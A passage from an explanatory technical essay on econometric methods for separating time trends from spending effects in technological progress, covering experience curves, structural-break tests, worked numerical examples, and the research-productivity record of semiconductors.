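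Here K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the forecasting horizon in years, and m is the number of past growth rates in the estimate. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress* extended this method to Wright's law. It estimated each law from only six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The Wright forecasts were only slightly better, even though they used actual future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Forecasts from the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. An earlier comparison by Alberth had found Wright's law far superior, but he measured the forecasting horizon in doublings of cumulative production instead of years.

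The formula for the errors explains why the two laws forecast almost equally well. If production keeps growing at its past average rate r, Wright's law multiplies the second term of the variance by r²/(r² + s²), where s is the standard deviation of that growth rate. For transistors, r is 0.582 and s is 0.122, so the factor is 0.96. With equal shocks, the typical ten-year error is only about 1.4% smaller than under Moore's law. Similar errors were likely even if production did drive down costs. Nagy and colleagues therefore concluded that telling the laws apart would require cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

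### Omitted trends and money that follows progress

Collinearity makes estimates imprecise. Leaving out one of the two variables makes them look precise, but it can also make them wrong. Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that estimates of learning from production are generally too high for this reason. His model needs only two equations. Let k be the yearly rate at which cost falls and z the growth rate of production, and assume that cumulative production grows at the same rate:

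k = b + c · z

z = d + ε · k

In the first equation, cost falls with time at rate b and with cumulative production at an elasticity of c. The second describes buyers. Their demand grows at rate d for outside reasons, such as rising incomes, and each 1% fall in cost raises purchases by ε%. An analyst who ignores the time trend and plots cost against cumulative production measures k/z. Solving the two equations gives

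k/z = (b + c · d) / (d + ε · b)

The measured exponent equals the true elasticity c if b is zero. Otherwise it is too high, as long as c · ε is below 1. Suppose that b is 0.20, c is 0.3, d is 0.10 and ε is 1.5. The measured exponent is then 0.575, nearly twice the true value, and the analyst would report that each doubling of production cuts costs by 33% instead of 19%. If production has no effect, so that c is zero, the measured exponent is still 0.5, or 29% per doubling. If demand grows only because cost falls, so that d is zero, the exponent is 1/ε whatever the value of c, and the experience curve measures only how buyers respond to price.

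If these errors cause an economic model to overestimate learning, the model will make heavy early investment look worthwhile for technologies that would have become cheaper anyway. For example, much of the improvement in solar panels came from advances in semiconductor electronics, but a curve based on panel production attributes that improvement to panel production.

One response is to add research spending as a separate variable. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, describe this two-factor learning curve:

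C = C₀ · (Z / Z₀)^(−w) · (R / R₀)^(−v)

R is research spending, and v is the elasticity of cost with respect to it. If the curve includes only production, the estimated w includes the effect of research. Ouassou and colleagues call this mainly a philosophical problem while research and production grow together, because the forecasts still work. It becomes a practical problem when research budgets stall but sales continue to rise. Analysts seldom use the two-factor curve because they lack research data and because a third trending variable makes collinearity worse.

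Reverse causation is also a problem for spending data, because progress attracts money. When an unexpectedly good chip raises sales and research budgets, performance and spending are both above trend, and the regression attributes the chip's success to spending that came after it. Using earlier spending can help, because next year's budget cannot have caused this year's chip. But if good luck persists for several years, last year's budget already reflects some of it. Companies also raise budgets when they expect progress.

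### Spurious regression and first differences

A regression can also find a strong relationship between two unrelated series. This easily happens when random shocks accumulate in both, because each series then drifts for long stretches, and two drifting series tend to look related. The usual significance tests assume independent errors, so they count every year of the shared drift as new evidence.

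A common warning sign is a Durbin-Watson statistic below the R². The Durbin-Watson statistic is close to 2 when neighbouring errors are unrelated and close to 0 when they are nearly the same. The R² is the share of variation that the regression explains. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* found a Durbin-Watson statistic below the R² in about half of its technologies.

The standard remedy is to regress yearly changes, or first differences, instead of levels:

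Δln y = b + c · Δln Q + error

The time trend b is now the intercept, and c depends on whether performance grew faster than usual in years when the stock did. Shared drift no longer counts as evidence. But the remedy discards most of the apparent information, because the standard error of c is roughly

σ / (s · √n)

where σ is the spread of the errors and s is the spread of the stock's growth rate. The transistor data, with cumulative production in place of Q, give a standard error of about 0.3 on an exponent of 0.85. For DRAM it is nearly 0.5 on an exponent of 0.68, which is too imprecise to rule out zero. Both exponents look far more certain on an ordinary experience curve.

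First differences help only if the regression has an intercept. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* left it out, so in its model costs could fall only when producers made more units. If cumulative production grows almost steadily, omitting the intercept again attributes the entire time trend to production. The paper warns that differencing in this form is not a good solution to spurious regression.

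Yearly changes also work less well for estimating the effect of research spending than that of production, because research takes a varying amount of time to reach products, so its effect is spread over several years of noisy changes. Five-year changes capture more of the effect, but forty years of data contain only eight five-year periods that don't overlap.

### American production in the Second World War

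A better solution is to find spending that changed for reasons unrelated to the technology. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942 because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper. By 1942 the official criteria for placing contracts put speed of delivery first and no longer included price. Output then levelled off and fell as battlefield needs changed.

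Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at about 400 in September 1943, dropped sharply by the spring of 1944 and never returned to the peak. The working hours needed for each car kept falling throughout. The decline in hours therefore did not depend on a high rate of output, but it could have come from either accumulated experience or time.

To separate these two, Lafond and colleagues compiled three datasets, each covering many products. The first has monthly working hours per unit for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second has an early and a late unit cost for 523 products. The third has monthly price indices for contracts in ten overlapping branches of the War Department. The main regressions relate changes in cost to changes in cumulative production and a common time trend.

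| Data | Correlation of experience with time | Elasticity of cost to experience | Monthly fall in cost from time | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 0.81 | 0.22 | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.4% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and time had contributed about equally. The correlations are still high, but the rule for effective sample size gives a value between a quarter and two thirds of the number of observations in these data, compared with a twentieth for the American productivity data.

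The exact split between time and experience is less certain than the finding that both have an effect. Nobody knows how much experience firms had before the war. Different assumptions about it often raise the share due to time, but Lafond and colleagues could not get that share above about 70% with plausible assumptions. When they allowed each branch in the contract data to have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original result. They also had no monthly figures for research, which grew quickly during the war. The time trend of 2.2% a month in the first dataset is too fast to be ordinary background progress, and probably partly reflects the new machinery that factories installed.

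The study is good evidence that higher production can lower costs, but its shares do not apply to computing. Wartime factories mostly made large numbers of fixed designs over a few years, whereas chip makers constantly replace their designs and get much of their progress from research. Outside shocks usually have this drawback because the cleanest ones tend to occur in unusual conditions.

### Comparing technologies and using prior knowledge

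Without a shock, an analyst can compare technologies on which spending grew at different rates. If b and c were the same for all of them, those with faster-growing stocks would improve faster, and a line fitted to the rates of improvement against the rates of stock growth would give both coefficients. This avoids the collinearity within each series, but common coefficients are a strong assumption. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew at 0.36 a year and that of solar panels at 0.32, yet wind turbines became cheaper at only 0.04 a year and solar panels at 0.12. No single pair of coefficients with a positive c can reproduce these rates.

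Comparing closely related technologies, such as several kinds of memory chip, makes the assumption more plausible, but these technologies tend to go through booms and slumps together, which leaves less variation in spending to compare. Reverse causation also remains a problem, because technologies that improve quickly attract more money.

Another option is to use outside knowledge about the coefficients. In Bayesian estimation, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible values, and updates it with the data. Erdil and colleagues recommend this when data are scarce, since it works even with fewer observations than parameters. But if the data determine only b + c · q, they cannot correct a mistaken prior about c, and the error carries over into the estimate of b. Bloom and colleagues used the most extreme kind of prior in their main estimate for the American economy,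 fixing λ at 1, and obtained a β of about 3.1.

Erdil and colleagues advise using wide priors unless there is independent evidence for narrower ones. They also warn against a prior informed by already having seen the data, because that counts the same evidence twice. An elasticity from an earlier study of the same chips isn't independent evidence either, even if someone else estimated it.

### A worked example

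The short artificial series below illustrates these methods. It follows the log-linear equation with b = 0.10 and c = 2, plus random errors of up to 0.03 a year. The logarithms of both series start at 0 in year 0. Spending is already in constant prices and added up into a stock. The stock grows at about 0.10 a year for five years, then more slowly.

| Year | Growth of stock | Growth of performance | ln Q | ln y |
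|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 2.11 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 2.22 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 2.36 |

Suppose first that the analyst is working in year 5 and has only the data up to that point.

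1. **Check the correlation between time and ln Q.** It is 0.9996 over the first five years. The six observations, including year 0, have an effective sample size of less than a hundredth of one observation.

2. **Fit each variable alone.** Time alone gives a growth rate of 0.30 a year, and spending alone gives an elasticity of 3.0. Both have an R² above 0.999, and the ratio of the growth rates of performance and the stock is also 3.0, as Sahal's formula predicts. The good fit says nothing about which variable matters.

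3. **Regress the yearly changes, with an intercept.** The estimate of c is 1.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and b is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.11. Neither is much use. Their combined effect at the average growth of the stock, b + 0.10 · c, is 0.304 with a standard error of only 0.009, so a forecast is fairly safe if spending keeps its pace.

4. **Add a prior if there is independent evidence.** Suppose that studies of similar technologies suggest a c of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The five years of data move this only to 1.95. The corresponding estimate of b is about 0.11, which is close to the truth only because the prior was right. A prior centred on 3 would have put b close to zero.

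5. **Test the forecasts on later data.** By year 10 the time-only trend forecasts about twice the actual performance, because it misses the slowdown in spending. The spending-only trend forecasts about two thirds of it, because it attributes all earlier progress to spending.

6. **Estimate again with the years in which spending slowed.** With all ten yearly changes, c is 1.94 with a standard error of 0.18, and b is 0.110 with a standard error of 0.013. Time and ln Q still have a correlation of 0.96, but the stock's growth rate now ranges from 0.01 to 0.11, which is wide enough for errors of this size.

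7. **Look for reverse causation.** In this series, spending followed a fixed plan. With real budgets, the analyst should check whether unusually good performance in one year predicts higher spending in the next, and whether c changes much when earlier spending replaces current spending. If either happens, the standard errors in step 6 understate the uncertainty.

8. **Calculate the effect of a freeze.** If the stock stopped growing, performance would grow at b, or 0.110 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.14. This assumes that both coefficients stayed the same for all ten years. If b had fallen in year 6, just as spending slowed, the regression would have attributed part of that fall to spending, and the estimate of c would be too high.

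## Testing whether the law or the spending changed

Structural-break tests check whether a model's coefficients, such as b and c in the last example, stayed the same throughout the data. Each test compares a model with constant coefficients to one whose coefficients change at some date, and checks whether the second fits better by more than noise would explain. The result applies only to the model the analyst chose. If that model leaves out spending, a budget freeze can look like a change in its coefficients.

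The tests are easiest to compare on one example. Suppose an analyst has forty yearly growth rates for some technology. They average 0.35 in the first twenty years and 0.25 in the last twenty, with a standard deviation of 0.15 around those averages.

### A date chosen in advance

The Chow test needs a model, the data and a suspected break date. The analyst fits the model once to all n observations and then separately to the observations before and after the date. The test statistic is

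F = [(S₀ − S₁) / k] / [S₁ / (n − 2k)]

S₀ is the sum of squared errors of the single model, S₁ is the sum for the two separate models, and k is the number of coefficients that may change. In the example k is 1, because the growth rate is the only coefficient. The two averages differ by 0.10, with a standard error of 0.15 · √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.047. The difference is 2.1 standard errors, and F is the square of that, 4.4. The 5% critical value is 3.84 in large samples and about 4.1 in a sample of forty, so the break is significant at the 5% level.

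This conclusion holds only if the date came from outside the data, for example from a change in technology that the analyst knew about beforehand. Someone who notices that growth slowed after 2004 and then tests 2004 has used the data to choose the date. Even when the date is chosen properly, a significant result may reflect a change at some other time, as Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. The formula also requires the noise to be equally large before and after the break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends the Wald test, which is closely related but does not have this requirement.

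### Searching for the date

Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to calculate the statistic for every possible break date and use the largest value. The ordinary critical values don't apply to that maximum, because each extra date gives noise another chance to produce a high value, although neighbouring dates share most of their data and so add less than separate tests would. Standard theory also doesn't cover the break date, because that parameter exists only if the hypothesis being tested, that there was no break, is false. Andrews (1993) solved this theoretical problem in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*.

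The table gives the 5% critical values that Andrews (2003) published in a correction with the same title. He obtained them by simulation, so the first value is 3.79 instead of the exact 3.84.

| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
| One date, in the middle | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 20% of the data | 6.40 | 9.13 |
| Middle 50% | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
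| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

Analysts usually search for a break in the middle 70% of the series. If they keep the critical value of 3.84, which is meant for a date chosen in advance, they will find a break in roughly one in three series that have none. With the correct value for a search, a growth rate must change by about 2.9 standard errors instead of two. The slowdown in the example has a test statistic of 4.4, or about 2.1 standard errors, so it counts as a break if the analyst named year 20 in advance, but not if a search found that date.

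This test, called Quandt-Andrews, has little power near the ends of the data. With forty years of observations it skips the last six, which matter most to a forecaster. It can also find breaks too often in small samples. Hansen applied it to a forecasting model of American GDP with seven coefficients and about fifty years of quarterly data. The largest statistic was 27. Under Andrews's theory, the probability of a statistic at least that large without a break is 0.008. When Hansen simulated the distribution for this dataset, the probability rose to 0.106, which is no longer significant.

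Andrews's critical values assume that the explanatory variables behave the same way throughout. Hansen shows that if one of them has a break of its own, the test may react to that break even though the coefficients never changed. This matters for hardware trends because a budget freeze is a break of this kind in spending. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) report that the critical values also perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent, as spending nearly always is.

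Simulated critical values, from a method called the bootstrap, reduce these problems. Boldea and Hall recommend them in every case, and describe the procedure as follows:

1. Fit the model to all the data without a break.
2. Multiply each error by a random number with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Add the new errors to the fitted values to make an artificial series with no break, leaving the actual spending figures as they are.
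4. Search this series for its largest break statistic.
5. Repeat 400 to 1,000 times, and see how often the artificial statistics exceed the real one.

Each artificial series contains the real budget freeze but no change in the coefficients. The freeze therefore raises the artificial statistics as well as the real one, and no longer counts as evidence that the law changed. Hansen's version works only if neighbouring errors are unrelated.

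A significant test result does not date the break precisely either. For the American GDP model, the best-fitting date was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% confidence interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave an interval from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011. When the date is this uncertain, a bend in performance that seems to fall in the same year as a budget freeze is weak evidence that one caused the other.

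### Several breaks

A test for one break can miss two breaks if growth slows and later returns to its old rate, because no single date separates a fast period from a slow one. The usual method for finding several breaks comes from Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron. The analyst supplies a model, a maximum number of breaks and a minimum length for each period. The minimum length is usually 15% of the data, which allows at most five breaks.

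The method chooses the break dates that minimise the total squared error. Trying every combination would take far too long in a large dataset, since even forty observations allow 575,757 ways to place five breaks. But forty observations contain only 820 unbroken stretches, so the algorithm in Bai and Perron (2003), *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, calculates the error of each stretch once and then finds the combination with the smallest total.

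The simplest way to choose the number of breaks is to test no break against one, then one against two, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, caution that this can stop too early, particularly when two breaks cancel out. They advise starting with a "double maximum" test, which takes the largest statistic over all numbers of breaks up to a set limit, and then counting the breaks one at a time. Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each step when up to five breaks are possible, so that the whole procedure finds a false break at most 5% of the time.

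With forty yearly observations of hardware, the method's shortest period has only six, too few to estimate several coefficients. According to Estima's software documentation, the method also cannot fit a trend whose slope changes without a jump in level, which is the shape of Nagy and colleagues' piecewise exponential. Applying the method to yearly growth rates avoids this problem, because the change in slope becomes a change in the average growth rate.

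### Random walks that look like broken trends

Accumulated shocks can look like a change of trend in all of these tests. Suppose the true growth rate is always 0.35, and each year adds a permanent random shock with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average growth rate over a decade then has a standard deviation of 0.047. Growth of 0.38 in one decade and 0.31 in the next would be ordinary, but on a chart the doubling time would appear to have lengthened from 1.8 to 2.2 years.

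Ordinary regression makes the illusion worse because it treats the errors as independent. For a straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance over twenty years of such data, it gives a standard error of about 0.007 on the slope, but the slope actually varies by about 0.037 from one random series to the next. A Chow test that uses the smaller figure will find breaks almost everywhere.

It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and take a trend that broke for a random walk. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that when a series fluctuates around such a trend, the standard tests cannot reject a random walk, however much data there is. He allowed for a drop in 1929 in a set of American economic series and for slower GNP growth after 1973, and then rejected the random walk for most of them. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further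 Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the two dates as if he had chosen them independently of the data, and proposed a test that searches the data for the date of the break.

Kejriwal and Lopez (2010), in *Unit Roots, Level Shifts and Trend Breaks in Per Capita Output*, describe testing for a trend break as circular. The right critical values depend on whether shocks accumulate, but a test for accumulating shocks depends on whether the trend broke. They also note that a random walk is the limiting case of a trend that breaks in every period, so an analyst who allows enough breaks can explain any random walk as a broken trend. Zivot and Andrews's test assumes that a random walk has no break, which can produce spurious evidence for a broken trend.

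Some procedures can test for a break whether shocks are temporary or accumulate. Casini and Perron describe two, one by Harvey and colleagues and one by Perron and Yabu. The first takes a weighted average of a test on levels, which suits temporary shocks, and a test on yearly changes, which suits accumulating ones. Kejriwal and Lopez used the two procedures on GDP per person in 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2006, allowing at most two breaks in those 137 years. After accounting for breaks this way, they found no evidence against a random walk. Hardware series are usually shorter, so a model with four or five breaks is suspect.

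### Monitoring new data

The tests so far look back over a complete dataset. Cumulative-sum monitoring, or CUSUM, checks each new observation as it arrives. It needs the old growth rate g₀, the usual size of the noise σ, an allowance κ and an alarm threshold h. To detect a slowdown, the analyst updates a running total each year:

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + (g₀ − g(t)) / σ − κ)

A year of slow growth raises the total, C, and a year of normal growth usually lowers it, though never below zero. The test signals a change when C exceeds h. Analysts usually set κ to half the change they want to detect, measured in units of σ. For a fall from 0.35 to 0.25 with σ = 0.15, κ is 0.33.

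A standard approximation implies that monitoring with a threshold of 4 takes about 11 years on average to detect this fall and gives a false alarm about once every 120 years. Lowering the threshold to 3 shortens the delay to about 8 years but increases false alarms to about one every 55 years.

The method assumes that g₀ and σ are right. If the analyst has overestimated the old growth rate, the total drifts upwards even though nothing has changed. Analysts can also use CUSUM statistics to test past data, but Casini and Perron advise against tests that do not model the break explicitly, because such tests can have little power. A large unmodelled break can inflate the noise estimate, which makes the break harder to detect.

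To account for spending, the analyst can replace g₀ with the growth rate that a law predicts from each year's actual spending. A budget freeze then lowers both the predicted and the actual growth rate, and the alarm sounds only if growth falls short of the prediction.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Bayesian change-point models give a probability for a break at each date. The analyst supplies a prior probability for each date, including a probability that no break occurred, and prior distributions for the coefficients. The model then calculates how probable the data are under each date:

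P(break at τ | data) ∝ P(break at τ) · P(data | break at τ)

Suppose that growth was 0.35 and that it either stayed there or fell to 0.25 ten years ago. If the ten yearly rates since then average 0.25, and each has noise of 0.15, the data are about nine times as probable under the fall as under the old rate. With so little data, the conclusion still depends heavily on the prior. An analyst who gave the fall a prior probability of 20% would now give it about 70%, but one who started at 5% would give it only about 33%. A very wide prior for the new growth rate also makes a break look less probable, because it puts most of its weight on rates that the data rule out.

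Markov-switching models describe growth as moving between a few hidden states. In the simplest version,

g(t) = μ(state) + error

with one average μ for fast growth and another for slow growth, and a fixed probability of staying in the same state each year. If that probability is 0.95, a state lasts 20 years on average. From the growth rates, the model estimates both averages, the switching probabilities and the chance that each year belongs to the fast state.

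These models suit economies that alternate between booms and recessions. If a hardware trend slows only once, the estimate of the switching probability depends on a single event. The models also imply that the fast state will return, which may be wrong if a physical limit ended it. A version in which the slow state is permanent is a change-point model.

### Two models, four outcomes

A change in the law of growth cannot be distinguished from a change in spending using performance data alone, so the analyst has to test two models of the same performance series. The first uses only time and is whichever curve fitted before the suspected bend, such as one with a constant growth rate or an exponentially increasing one. The second is one of the laws of growth that include spending, with a spending series that suits that law and a lag chosen in advance.

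The law must fit the data from before the bend, because it cannot have changed if it never held. The analyst then searches both models for a break over the same range of dates, using simulated critical values. This search has four possible outcomes.

| Time-only model | Model with spending | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | No detectable change in the law or in the effect of spending |
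| Breaks | Stable | Spending changed and the law held |
| Breaks | Breaks | The law changed, and spending may have changed as well |
| Stable | Breaks | The law changed, but a change in spending hid it |

A change in the law is easy to overlook when a change in spending offsets it, because the performance chart still looks straight. Suppose Kurzweil's law, g = c₁ · c₂ · N, holds for twenty years with growth of 0.35. In year 20, the coefficient c₁ · c₂ halves and spending N doubles. Growth stays at 0.35, so the time-only model shows no change, but the industry now spends twice as much for the same progress. If spending later returned to its old level, growth would fall to 0.175.

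When both models break, we can use the old coefficients to divide the change in performance growth between the change in spending and the change in the law. Suppose the log-linear equation has b = 0.15 and c = 2. The growth rate of the stock of spending fell from 0.10 a year before the break to 0.08 afterwards, and the growth rate of performance fell from 0.35 to 0.25. Under the old law, performance would have grown at 0.15 + 2 · 0.08 = 0.31 in the later period. Slower spending growth accounts for 0.04 of the fall, and the change in the law accounts for the other 0.06.

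The outcome that needs the most care is the one where the time-only model breaks and the spending model does not, because a weak test can make the spending model appear stable. The spending model usually has more coefficients, which raises the test's critical value, and collinearity makes those coefficients imprecise. The analyst should therefore also report how large a change in the coefficients the test could have missed.

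The spending model can also show a break when the law has not changed. Casini and Perron note that the test finds breaks that never happened if performance and accumulated spending drift apart at random instead of moving together in the long run. Regressing yearly changes avoids this. The estimated effect of spending also changes if companies start to tie their budgets more closely to sales, because this changes the bias from reverse causation. Casini and Perron still recommend using ordinary regression to find the break, then checking whether the bias changed.

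Whether the law seems to have changed also depends on which law the analyst assumes. In the earlier example of the Jones law, performance grew steadily at 0.15 a year for forty years while research spending grew at 3%, and the law never changed. Under Kurzweil's law, growth should have risen along with spending, so an analyst who assumed that law would conclude from the same data that it had deteriorated every year, even though the trend was straight. No break test can determine which of these two accounts is correct.

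### From double-exponential to exponential growth

The table below applies the comparison to an artificial dataset in which the growth rate doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 over twenty years and then stays there. The last two columns show the spending that would produce this history under each law if the law did not change. Both spending series start at 1. For the Jones law, λ is 1 and β is 0.2.

| Year | Growth rate g | ln A | Buyers' spending (Kurzweil) | Research spending (Jones) |
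|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.178 | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 0.212 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 2.02 |
| 15 | 0.252 | 2.95 | 1.68 | 3.03 |
| 20 | 0.300 | 4.33 | 2.00 | 4.75 |
| 25 | 0.300 | 5.83 | 2.00 | 6.42 |
| 30 | 0.300 | 7.33 | 2.00 | 8.66 |
| 40 | 0.300 | 10.33 | 2.00 | 15.78 |

Kurzweil's law is the easier one to check. The analyst plots the growth rate against the level of spending, with one point for each year. If the law holds, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope c₁ · c₂. In the table the slope is 0.15. The points move up the line for twenty years until they reach a spending level of 2 and a growth rate of 0.30. When spending levels off, the points stay there, so this plot remains straight even though the performance chart bends at that date.

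A change in the law moves the points off the line. If the coefficient dropped to 0.10 in year 20, growth would fall to 0.20, and later increases in spending would move the points up a flatter line. The coefficient may also decline gradually. If spending kept doubling every twenty years after year 20 while growth stayed at 0.30, the points would move horizontally to the right, and the slope of a line from the origin to the latest point would be 0.106 in year 30 and 0.075 in year 40. If the points form a straight line that misses the origin, Kurzweil's law never held.

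Noise in real data makes a change in slope harder to detect. With yearly noise of 0.15, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.023 for the twenty years before the freeze and 0.017 for the twenty years after it. The slope would have to change by more than a third for the difference between the two estimates to exceed two standard errors.

The Jones law requires a different plot, because the growth rate depends on the level of technology as well as on spending. The analyst plots ln g + β · ln A against ln I, and a stable law gives a straight line with slope λ. The last column of the table shows spending that fits the law. Growth in research spending rises from 6.5% a year in year 0 to 9.5% just before year 20, then drops to 6% and stays there. By year 40, the budget is more than three times its level in year 20.

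Under the Jones law, research spending must grow at 6% a year (β · g / λ, or 0.2 · 0.30) to keep the growth rate constant. If spending had stayed constant from year 20, the growth rate would have fallen to 0.136 by year 40.

The two laws can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same history. Suppose the figures up to year 20 are those in the earlier table, so both laws fit, and growth stays at 0.30 afterward. The table below shows the conclusions for two possible paths of spending after year 20.

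| After year 20 | Kurzweil's law | Jones law |
|---|---|---|
| Both budgets stop growing | The law held | The law changed, and θ is 3.3 times higher by year 40 |
| Both budgets grow at 6% a year | The law changed, and c₁ · c₂ falls from 0.15 to 0.045 by year 40 | The law held |

If spending freezes and progress doesn't slow, the Jones law implies that research became more productive. Kurzweil's law implies that money became less effective when a growing budget doesn't accelerate progress. Even within the Jones law, the conclusion can depend on β. With a β of 0.1, the budget would need to grow only 3% a year to avoid a slowdown, and collinearity usually leaves β too uncertain to tell whether the required growth is 3% or 6%.

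Testing the log-linear equation requires a separate plot of the hardware growth rate against the growth rate of accumulated spending. If the law is stable, the points fall on a straight line with slope c that crosses the vertical axis at b. Under a stable law, the bend can occur only if the growth rate of accumulated spending stopped rising in year 20.

### How long a break takes to become visible

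Even with the right law and good spending data, a recent break may be impossible to detect. Suppose, as before, that the growth rate falls from 0.35 to 0.25, and that the analyst knows both the old rate and the date of the change. The change becomes detectable when the estimated new rate differs from the old one by two standard errors. How long that takes depends on the kind of noise.

If the noise is independent from year to year, a bad year lowers performance only temporarily. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of performance over n years has a slope with a standard error of

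σ / √(n · (n² − 1) / 12)

With σ at 0.15 and five years of data, the standard error is 0.047. The fall of 0.10 is just over two standard errors, so the break can be detected after about five years.

If the noise accumulates as a random walk, the best estimate of the new rate is the average of the yearly growth rates, with a standard error of

σ / √n

This falls to 0.05 only after nine years. The difference between five and nine years comes entirely from an assumption about the noise that can hardly be tested with a short series.

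These figures are favourable. When the true fall is exactly two standard errors, an analyst has only about an even chance of detecting the break, because the observed fall is as likely to be below the true one as above it. The table shows the delay for a better chance of detection and for an old rate that the analyst has to estimate.

| Situation | Independent noise | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
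| Old rate known, even chance of detection | 5 years | 9 years |
| Old rate known, 80% chance of detection | 6 years | 18 years |
| Old rate estimated from 20 earlier years, even chance | 5 years | 17 years |

With accumulating noise and only nine earlier years of data, the difference can never reach two standard errors, however long the analyst waits, because the old rate stays too uncertain. The break is even harder to detect if its date is unknown. At Andrews's critical value of 8.68, an analyst with forty years of earlier data would need nearly forty more to have an even chance of finding it.

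A shift from double-exponential to exponential growth is harder to detect than a fall of this kind, because the growth rate stops rising but doesn't drop. In the dataset above, performance ten years after the shift is a factor of 1.8 below the old curve. Noise of 0.15 a year typically accumulates to a factor of 1.6 over the same period, so the gap is only about 1.2 standard errors. It takes 13 to 14 years to reach two standard errors, even if the analyst knows the old curve exactly.

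More frequent observations help only if the noise is temporary. If the noise accumulates, the precision of an average growth rate depends on the length of the period, and ten years of quarterly figures contain no more information about that rate than the first and last values. Combining data from several technologies that follow the same law can shorten the wait. If four of them slowed by the same amount at the same time, and their noise were unrelated, the nine-year wait would fall to about two and a half years. Chips that share factories and customers have much of their noise in common, so the real saving would be smaller.

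## Semiconductors since the 1970s

Computer chips are the best-documented case for these methods because economists have assembled records of both their progress and the industry's research spending. Since 1971, transistor counts have grown fairly steadily while research effort has risen many times over. Periods when progress or spending changed pace are more informative than these long-run averages, and the main candidates are the mid-1990s, mid-2000s and mid-2010s.

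### Eighteen times the research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth of transistor counts with the research effort behind it. The paper assumes a constant growth rate of 0.35 a year instead of using yearly figures, because transistor counts had doubled about every two years since 1971.

To measure research effort, they collected the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. They divided each year's spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college, and they call the result the effective number of researchers.

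Between 1971 and 2014 the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold, a growth rate of 0.068 a year. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate per effective researcher, therefore fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. The version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020 has the same 18-fold figure. Because they held the growth rate constant, the whole fall in productivity comes from the spending data.

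### The same record under three laws

Bloom and colleagues tested an equation of the same form as Kurzweil's law, with the growth rate proportional to the number of researchers. If the coefficient had stayed constant, the 18-fold rise in research would have raised the growth rate from 0.35 to 6.3 a year, and transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014. Growth stayed at 0.35, so the coefficient must have fallen to an eighteenth of its original value. Under this equation, that fall is a large change in the law of growth, but a coefficient that has to fall for 43 years in a row suggests that the law never held.

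Kurzweil's law would probably fail even with his own measure, buyers' spending. Semiconductor Digest cites figures from the market research firm IC Insights showing that research spending averaged 14.6% of chip sales from 1978 to 2019. For research spending to stay near that share while growing so much, sales must also have risen many times over.

The Jones law fits the record without any change in the law of growth. Constant growth at rate g requires research effort to grow at β · g / λ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, that is 0.07 a year, close to the actual 0.068. This match is not evidence for the law, because Bloom and colleagues calculated β by dividing one growth rate by the other, so any two constant rates would have fitted equally well.

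The estimate does explain why research productivity fell so fast in such a successful industry. A β of 0.2 is low compared with the 4.5 to 7.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for corn yields, so a given percentage improvement makes further progress much harder in corn than in chips. Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so much and made so much progress.

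If the stock of research also grew at 0.068 a year, the log-linear equation fits without a change of law for any b and c with b + 0.068 · c = 0.35. As with any steady trend, the averages cannot show how much of the progress came with time.

### What counts as an idea

Several critics think Bloom and colleagues started from the wrong expectation. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, commenting on a 25-fold figure rather than the 18-fold one, points out that chips had become 2^25, or about 32 million, times as dense. It says it is unsurprising that doubling a density of 32 million takes 25 times as many researchers as doubling a density of one. This is consistent with the Jones law, in which a 25-fold fall in research productivity over 25 doublings gives a β of 0.19.

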